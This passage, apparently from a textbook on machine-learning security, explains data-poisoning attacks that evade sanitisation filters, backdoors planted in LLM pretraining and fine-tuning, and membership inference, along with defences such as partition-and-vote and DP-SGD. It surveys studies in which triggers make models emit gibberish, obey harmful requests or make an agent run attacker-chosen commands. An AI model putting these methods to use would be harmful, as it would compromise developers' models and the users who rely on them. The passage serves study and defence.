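No heuristic can beat the true optimum of the two-level problem, so where the heuristic did better, the two-level solvers must have missed that optimum or fitted the poison to the wrong data. The experiments were small, with 300 or 400 training images, and the learner did not filter its data. Examples in the middle of the wrong class should have a high loss, which some filters detect. The result shows that an attacker needs little skill against an undefended linear model.

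### Filters and the attacks that defeated them

The obvious defence is to remove suspicious examples before training, which researchers call data sanitisation. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters. Each discards the examples with the highest value of one quantity:

- the distance from the average of the example's own class
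- the same distance measured only along the line that joins the two class averages
- the loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included
- the part of the example that lies outside the main directions in which the data vary
- the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour

Koh and colleagues found that the filters stopped every existing attack they tried. They then designed three new attacks that include the filters as constraints in the two-level problem, so each poisoned example has to pass them. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

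An attacker can defeat the nearest-neighbour filter by repeating a poisoned point, because six copies of the same point each have a fifth-nearest neighbour at distance zero. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, copies of two distinct poisoned points can do as much damage as any more varied set.

The distance filter fails for a different reason, which is easiest to see with many features. Suppose an example has 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly every clean example then lies about 100 from the average of its class, so the filter has to accept points at that distance. An attacker who supplies 3% of the class can place all the poison at distance 99 in a single direction. Every poisoned point passes the filter, and together they shift the class average by about 3, which is three standard deviations along that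 direction. Clean examples lie just as far from the average, but in different directions, so their effects on it cancel.

An attacker can get past the loss filter by first choosing weights that fit the training data well but have a high test error, then looking for poisoned examples that lead training to those weights. The poisoned model fits these examples well, so their loss is low.

These attackers knew the clean training set, the test set and the learner's procedure, which is more than most real attackers know. The models were linear, and a person might still have noticed something odd in the poisoned emails. Even so, the results undermine the assumption behind this kind of filter, which *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes as the belief that poison lies far from clean data. The paper notes that optimised attacks violate this assumption.

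### Losses that limit the pull of an example

A learner can instead keep all the data and change the loss. A trimmed loss leaves out the k largest losses and averages the rest. With k = 1, it gives the right answer of 0 for the 100 numbers, even under the squared loss. A bounded loss, such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(m)), which never exceeds 1, levels off when an example fits very badly. On the ten examples used earlier, cross-entropy was lower for a classifier with five errors than for one with a single bad error. The sigmoid loss ranks them correctly, at 0.116 for the classifier with one error and 0.5 for the classifier with five.

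Neither loss is convex in general, so gradient descent may stop at a poor local minimum. The attack with low-loss poison should also work against both learners because, like the loss filter, they treat high loss as the sign of poison. When poisoned examples fit better than unusual clean ones, trimming removes the clean ones.

Clipping involves a similar trade-off, which Halder and colleagues calculated for heavy-tailed data, where rare large values carry much of the information. If clean values exceed u with probability 1/u², for u of at least 1, clipping every value at τ before averaging lowers the clean average by exactly 1/τ. A share ε of poison can then shift the average by roughly ετ. With 1% poison, the best limit is around τ = 10, where each error is about 0.1. With 4%, the best limit is around 5 and each error is about 0.2. The squared error at the best limit therefore grows in proportion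 to ε, so a small share of poison does relatively more harm than under the ε² rule. Some trainers instead limit the size of each example's gradient, a method also used for privacy.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also reduces each example's influence. If the learner adds a penalty t² to the average squared error, the best t for the 100 numbers falls from 10 to 5. But the penalty also shrinks estimates from clean data, and experimental results differ on whether it helps against poisoning. Cinà and colleagues found that strongly regularised classifiers withstood their attacks better. Koh and colleagues warn that more regularisation can make a learner more vulnerable, because the model is less able to fit a few poisoned points.

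Both can be right, because the effect of flexibility depends on where the poison lies. A flexible model may fit poison that lies away from the clean data without changing its other predictions, while a less flexible one has to tilt its whole decision boundary. Poison in the middle of a class harms even a flexible model, because fitting it means misclassifying the clean points nearby. Regularisation is therefore an unreliable defence unless the defender knows where the attacker will place the poison.

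### A trigger as a feature that predicts the label

Robust losses rely on a majority of clean examples to limit the effect of a poisoned minority. In a backdoor attack, the attacker supplies every training example that contains the trigger, so there are no clean examples among them to outweigh the poisoned ones.

A backdoor trigger can be modelled as an extra input to logistic regression, equal to 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, with weight b. Clean examples do not change b, because their extra input is 0 and so the gradient with respect to b is 0. If the attacker's label is +1, each poisoned example raises b by an amount proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is the example's margin. ERM therefore puts weight on the trigger as it would on any feature that predicts the label, including the non-robust features that occur in natural images. Accuracy on clean data does not reveal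 the backdoor, because b has no effect on those predictions.

The same arithmetic suggests that the number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share. In one pass of SGD with batches of size K, the total change in b is

(η/K) × the sum of 1/(1 + exp(m)) over the poisoned examples.

The number of clean examples does not appear. Clean examples can affect b only indirectly, by changing the margins of the poisoned examples or because more clean examples give weight decay more steps in which to shrink b. A language model has no separate weight for a trigger, so the argument is only suggestive for language models.

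### A constant number of documents

Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of a language model's training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web text. Their attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size they used about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens per weight.

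The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, which is high for incoherent text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

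The same pattern held for fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues trained the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Packing many poisoned examples into each batch made a related attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor from this attack, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in. The pretraining experiments stopped before the stages that turn a model into an assistant, and producing gibberish, the behaviour they taught, is easy to learn.

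### Harder behaviours and later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) added those later stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. The trigger was either ordinary text that a user's own request might contain or a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all the clean training.

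| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of prompts without the trigger, and they scored as well as clean models on capability tests, so ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

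These results limit how far the figure of 250 documents applies. At 0.1%, the poison amounts to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 with the rare trigger, success in the largest model fell to 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Hu and colleagues tried to implant a harder behaviour, needed it to survive more training, and measured success differently. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, so they did not test whether the required number of documents stays constant as the data grow.

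In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an outsider could get poison into training data by posting comments on public web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments that they inserted into stored copies of such pages, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters of one open dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 documents in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. The estimate is probably too high for sites that block automated posting, and it covers only one set of filters.

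Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, without any trigger. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, pretrained models of every size chose the favoured company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After clean fine-tuning, the effect was 7.4 points in a model with 65 million weights and 2.6 points in one with 1.3 billion. Larger models lost more of the poison's effect here, whereas in the study by Hu and colleagues larger models showed more of it. One possible reason is that a preference without a trigger affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes, while a backdoor stays inactive during fine-tuning and so does not add to the loss that fine-tuning reduces. This is a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

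### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to dilute the poison, though most people would expect it to. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data makes a backdoor stronger.

Clarke and colleagues took a small network that could already read MNIST digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then labelled 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised the figure to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the effect of adding clean data depended on which digits were added.

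Their explanation is that the poisoned examples do not show which of their features causes the label. Suppose an example has a task feature of size 10, which indicates the kind of input, and a trigger feature of size 1. If the only training example is a poisoned one, (10, 1) with target 1, the exact solution with the smallest norm is (10/101, 1/101). On an input that contains the trigger but belongs to another task, (0, 1), the model predicts 0.01. Adding a clean example of the same task, (10, 0) with target 0, rules out the task feature as the cause of the label. The only exact solution is then (0, 1), and the prediction on the triggered input rises to 1.

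Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model. They took 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German, and put the name Michael in every prompt. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists from the uninstructed model, with other names or none in the prompts, the trained model answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. There was no effect when they replaced the 100,000 lists with unrelated instructions and answers.

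With a penalty on the weights and many examples, their regression model predicts that the share of the behaviour transferred to triggered prompts is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly the penalty resists using the task and the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, L is 0.03 for the poisoned lists alone and 0.76 with the clean ones. The formula also puts a limit on dilution, since no amount of clean data can raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p). With 250 poisoned examples that limit is 0.14.

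The finding is compatible with attacks that need a constant number of documents, because a pretraining corpus always contains plenty of clean text for contrast. It does weaken one defence, since a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may find nothing, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data. The effect may not be universal. The language models were small, the effect disappeared when plain SGD replaced the usual optimiser in the German experiment, and with enough poison one of the models learned the behaviour without any clean data.

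### Voting among models trained on separate data

Filters and robust losses all depend on some guess about what poison looks like. Partition and vote, a method that Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, needs only a limit on how many examples the attacker changes. It works as follows:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts by a fixed rule that depends only on that example, such as a hash of its contents.
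2. Train one model on each part, with the random seed fixed in advance.
3. Classify a new input by majority vote, with a fixed rule for ties.

The certificate follows by counting. If an attacker adds or removes one example, the other examples stay in their parts, so only one part changes and only one model can change its vote. The worst change takes a vote from the winning class and gives it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 2. After r additions or removals, the lead has fallen by at most 2r. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

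2r < (votes for the winner) − (votes for the runner-up).

Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition, because the new version may belong in a different part. The rule in step 1 has to place each example without regard to the others. If the learner cut a sorted list into equal pieces, one addition could shift examples across every later cut and change many models.

Suppose a learner splits the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 250 parts of about 200 images and trains one model on each. If 150 models vote "frog" and 60 vote "truck", the lead is 90, and the prediction withstands any 44 additions or removals, or any 22 alterations. The guarantee covers gradient matching, hidden clusters and backdoors. For an input with a trigger and the same lead, adding up to 44 poisoned images to the training set does not change the prediction.

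Splitting the data reduces accuracy, because each model learns from only 1/k of it. More parts allow a larger lead in the vote, but they also produce weaker models, which agree less often. Against the attack on pretraining, this defence looks impractical. Withstanding 250 added documents requires a lead of at least 501 votes, so a developer would need at least 501 language models. With exactly 501, each would be trained on about 0.2% of the text, and all of them would have to agree.

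## What a low training loss reveals about the training data

Poisoning requires the ability to add examples to the training set. An attacker who can only query the finished model may still learn which examples the set contained, because ERM directly lowers the loss on those examples and lowers it on others only as far as the learned patterns generalise. Researchers call this attack membership inference. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with one disease, anyone whose record was in the training set has that disease.

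### From the training gap to the attacker's advantage

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, measure the attack with a game. A coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a random training example (a member) or a fresh example from the same distribution. The attacker queries the model and guesses which it was. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, the false-positive rate is the share of fresh examples that the attacker calls members, and

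advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and B, and the attacker answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B. On average, the attacker gives this answer for a share R/B of fresh examples and Rₙ/B of training examples. Averaged over training sets, the advantage is therefore

(R − Rₙ) / B,

which is the gap between test and training loss, divided by B.

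With the zero-one loss, B is 1 and the attacker guesses "member" exactly when the model is correct. If the model is correct on 99% of training examples and 80% of test examples, the advantage is 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19, and the attacker wins the game 59.5% of the time. Against the network that fitted random CIFAR-10 labels, the same rule would have an advantage of about 0.9.

A large gap between training and test loss is enough for a membership inference attack to work, but the attack can also succeed when the gap is small. Yeom and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can train a model to give prearranged answers on secret inputs, which are derived from the training examples with a key. Anyone with the key can then tell almost perfectly whether an example was in the training data, though the model's loss on ordinary test data hardly changes.

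### Why average success misleads

The attacker with an advantage of 0.19 also wrongly labels 80% of non-members as members. Among 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training set, the rule flags 99 members and 7,920 non-members, so being flagged raises the probability that a person was in the training set only from 1% to about 1.2%.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) compare two imaginary attacks that try to tell whether a user's data was in the training set. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses on the rest, while the second is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first reveals any user's membership with certainty. Carlini and colleagues therefore judge an attack by its true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

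A simple threshold on the loss fails by this standard. Against a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, it correctly predicted whether an image was in the training set 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It correctly identified all of the 1% with the highest loss as non-members. A high loss is good evidence that an image was not in the training set, but an image may have a low loss only because it is easy to classify.

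### Comparing the model with others

To separate easy images from members, an attacker can measure how other models treat the same image. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues works as follows:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the example in question.
2. For each model, record φ = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability it gives the correct class. With two classes, φ is the margin.
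3. Fit one Gaussian to the values from models trained with the example and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Compute φ for the target model and divide its density under the first Gaussian by its density under the second.
5. Answer "member" if this ratio exceeds a threshold chosen for the desired false-positive rate.

Suppose that both Gaussians have a standard deviation of 1 and that the target model gives the values below.

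| | Easy image | Unusual image |
|---|---|---|
| Average φ without training on the image | 6 | 0 |
| Average φ after training on the image | 6.5 | 4 |
| φ in the target model | 6.5 | 4 |
| Loss in the target model | 0.0015 | 0.018 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.13 | 2,981 |

A loss threshold would rank the easy image as more likely to be a member. The likelihood ratio shows that the easy image's loss is almost no evidence either way, while the unusual image was almost certainly in the training set.

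With 256 reference models, Carlini and colleagues obtained these results:

| Attack | Data | Average accuracy | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | CIFAR-10 | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| Loss threshold | CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | CIFAR-100 | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The drawback is the compute needed to train the reference models, which *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls the main obstacle to routine audits. A later attack, RMIA, needs far fewer reference models because it compares the example with many others from the same population. But *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) cites evidence that LiRA is at least as strong as RMIA when the attacker can train more than 128 reference models.

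Jebreel and Sánchez also argue that earlier tests overstated LiRA's effectiveness, because the target networks were far more confident on training images than a well-tuned product would be. They repeated the CIFAR-10 attack on networks with stronger regularisation and on networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test loss divided by training loss | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
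|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA set-up | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| Stronger regularisation | 98.8% | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| Stronger regularisation, pretrained on ImageNet | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

Between the first two rows, the accuracy gap shrank only from 6.3 to 4.7 points, while the loss ratio fell by a factor of nearly 40. The loss ratio is therefore the better warning sign of leakage, and it can be computed without running an attack. Leakage also fell with no drop in test accuracy, but pretraining protects only the images used in the later training, not those from ImageNet.

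A real attacker also has to set the threshold without knowing which examples are members. When Jebreel and Sánchez used the reference models to set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate on the regularised networks averaged 0.033%. If members made up 1% of the candidates, they made up only about two thirds of the flagged images. The set of flagged images also changed considerably between runs, so a single run does not reliably show which people need protection.

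### Large language models

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, which leaves weaker evidence of membership than the many passes used to train image models. Early papers nevertheless reported attacks on language models with an AUC of around 0.8. AUC is the probability that an attack scores a random member of the training set higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

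Many of those results came from flawed test sets. Researchers had taken members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so the two groups differed in topic and wording. Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that classifiers with no access to the model could beat the published attacks on such sets.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by choosing members at random. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and ran LiRA. After one pass over about 20 tokens per weight, a common training recipe, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. Repeating the data had a larger effect, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

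Identifying a member is also much easier than recovering its text. Of the 1,000 examples with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members, but Hayes and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the most exposed one.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a model with published training data. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining. The reference model came from the developer's run, which used the same data in the same order except for the replaced passages.

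Training once on documents the model had never seen raised their average log-probability per token by 0.022 more than that of their partners. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the effect varied so much between documents that it rarely identified an inserted document. The AUC was 0.767, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the comparison found only 3.8% of members. At that rate, if one document in 500 is a member, more than 99% of flagged documents are non-members. A version that allows for the noise in each document's score found 8.8% of members. Attacks without a reference model had an AUC of at most 0.566.

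Evidence about a collection is much stronger, because the variation averages out. The mean difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations, so over 13 pairs it is about 0.71 × √13 = 2.6 standard errors. A test at the 5% level would then detect training on the collection 80% of the time. An outsider with only the published checkpoint from before this stage would need 87 pairs.

However, the comparison documents have to be similar to the ones being audited. ArXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had held out still gained 0.042 per token, probably because the model had trained on so many other arXiv papers. Training on a particular paper accounted for a gain of only 0.023. An auditor without matched non-members could easily mistake training on similar papers for training on the audited papers.

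Documents are easier to detect when the training data contain several copies of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though each figure for repeated papers is based on only about 100 pairs. These experiments used models with up to a billion weights. Hayes and colleagues found that leakage rose with model size when the amount of data stayed fixed, so larger models may leak more if their training data do not grow in proportion.

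### Why accuracy may require memorising rare examples

If memorisation were only a side effect of careless training, better regularisation could remove it. Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that some of it may be necessary for high accuracy. A learner memorises an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably would not have done so otherwise. The argument has four premises:

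1. Data contain many small subpopulations, such as unusual views of a truck, and together these make up a substantial share of the distribution.
2. Many subpopulations appear in the training set exactly once, and the other examples do not reveal the label of that single example.
3. The learner cannot tell whether a single example stands for a subpopulation common enough to appear again or for one so rare that it hardly matters.
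4. Fitting the label of the single example helps the model to classify later examples from the same subpopulation.

A learner with nearly the lowest possible error must therefore fit most of these single examples, including the ones that turn out to be useless.

Suppose 50,000 training images are drawn from a ten-class distribution that includes 5,000 subpopulations, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000. Together, these subpopulations make up 10% of all images. About 1,840 of them appear exactly once in the training set, and those account for 3.7% of future images. A learner that does not memorise the single examples can only guess the labels of these future images, so it loses about 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

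If the data also includes 200,000 subpopulations that are each 100 times rarer, about 1,980 of these also appear once, but fitting them improves accuracy by less than 0.04 points. The learner cannot tell the two kinds of example apart, so it also memorises data of almost no use. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) makes the same point about the third premise.

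The second premise is the most open to challenge because it depends on what else the learner knows. In Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments, pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy and reduced leakage, perhaps because a network with better general features can predict an unusual image's label without having seen the image. The conclusion also weakens when many labels are wrong, since fitting a wrong label does harm, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that image generators memorise common examples before rare ones, but Feldman's argument does not directly apply to these models because they learn to produce images rather than labels.

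### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the trained model. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible models,

P(model in E, trained on S) ≤ e^ε · P(model in E, trained on S′) + δ.

Here ε measures privacy loss, not the size of a perturbation. The small number δ allows for a rare failure of the guarantee.

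Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, achieves this by changing the update rule:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ separately for each example in a random batch of about K examples.
2. Clip it: if gᵢ is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
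4. Multiply the result by η/K and subtract it from the weights.
5. Add the privacy loss of this step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the chosen budget.

Clipping limits one example's effect on the sum to at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. If each of T steps has a privacy loss of ε₀, the total is at most Tε₀, because the probability ratios multiply. Practical accounting methods give a much smaller bound by using the random choice of batches and the exact shape of the noise.

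The definition directly limits membership inference. Let E be the set of models for which the attacker would call a given example a member. Then

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, an attacker can identify at most 0.27% of members if ε is 1, and at most 5.5% if ε is 4. At ε = 8 the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees no protection, although actual attacks may still identify few members. Yeom and colleagues proved that the attacker's advantage is at most e^ε − 1 when δ is zero, a similar bound that is informative only for ε below 0.69.

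The same inequality shows why privacy conflicts with fitting every example, which Feldman argues is needed for the best accuracy. If a network would guess the label of an unseen subpopulation correctly 10% of the time, training on one example from it with ε = 1 raises this to at most about 27%. In the example with 50,000 images, accuracy is then at least 2.7 percentage points lower than if the network fitted every example.

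Noise also makes training harder. For a network with 1.65 million weights and σ = 1, the noise in one step has a length of about 1,285C, while the clipped gradients of 100 examples add up to at most 100C. Most of the movement in each step is therefore random, and training needs large batches and many steps to average it out.

Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, report that DP-SGD lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 70.1% to 54.1% and made LiRA less successful on every group of images, from the least to the most memorised. But they used σ = 0.05, which lets one example move a step by 20 standard deviations of the noise, so the formal guarantee must be extremely weak. A strong guarantee would probably have lowered accuracy further. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still describes a large accuracy gap even at moderate privacy budgets. The gap is smaller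 if only the labels are secret, because the trainer can then add less noise.

### Do adversarially trained networks leak more?

Adversarial training makes a network more robust on its training images than on new ones, so adversarially trained networks should leak more about their training data than standard ones, especially after robust overfitting.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six methods of robust training, three of them based on certified bounds, and found that all six increased leakage. On CIFAR-10, the best attack's advantage was up to 3.5 times as large as for an ordinary network, and on a set of face photographs it was up to 4.5 times as large. Part of the increase is visible in the accuracy on unmodified images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was right on 99% of training images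 and 87% of test images, compared with 100% and 95% for an ordinary network. Guessing "member" whenever the model is right therefore has an advantage of 0.12 instead of 0.05. Song and colleagues achieved a larger advantage by also measuring the loss on attacked versions of each image.

Those are average measures, but Luo and Li also found high leakage at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA identified 20.3% of the members for CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD and 12.1% for networks trained with TRADES. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 67.2% and 52.6%. Carlini and colleagues had found 8.4% on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100 for ordinary networks, but with different architectures, so the comparison is rough.

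Adding DP-SGD to adversarial training is a poor remedy at present. In Luo and Li's experiments, it cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81% to below 39%. Luo and Li propose penalising the variance of the losses within each batch, which discourages large differences in loss between hard and easy examples. This gives no privacy guarantee. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, it lowered the share of members identified from 20.3% to 12.4%, while robust accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. On CIFAR-100, the share of members identified fell only from 67.2% to 64.7%.

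Robust networks may not have to leak more about their training data. The best recent ones train mostly on generated images and use each real image far less often, which should narrow the gap between training and test loss. Neither Song and colleagues nor Luo and Li tested networks of this kind. An audit would also have to include the image generator, because it was trained on the same real images.
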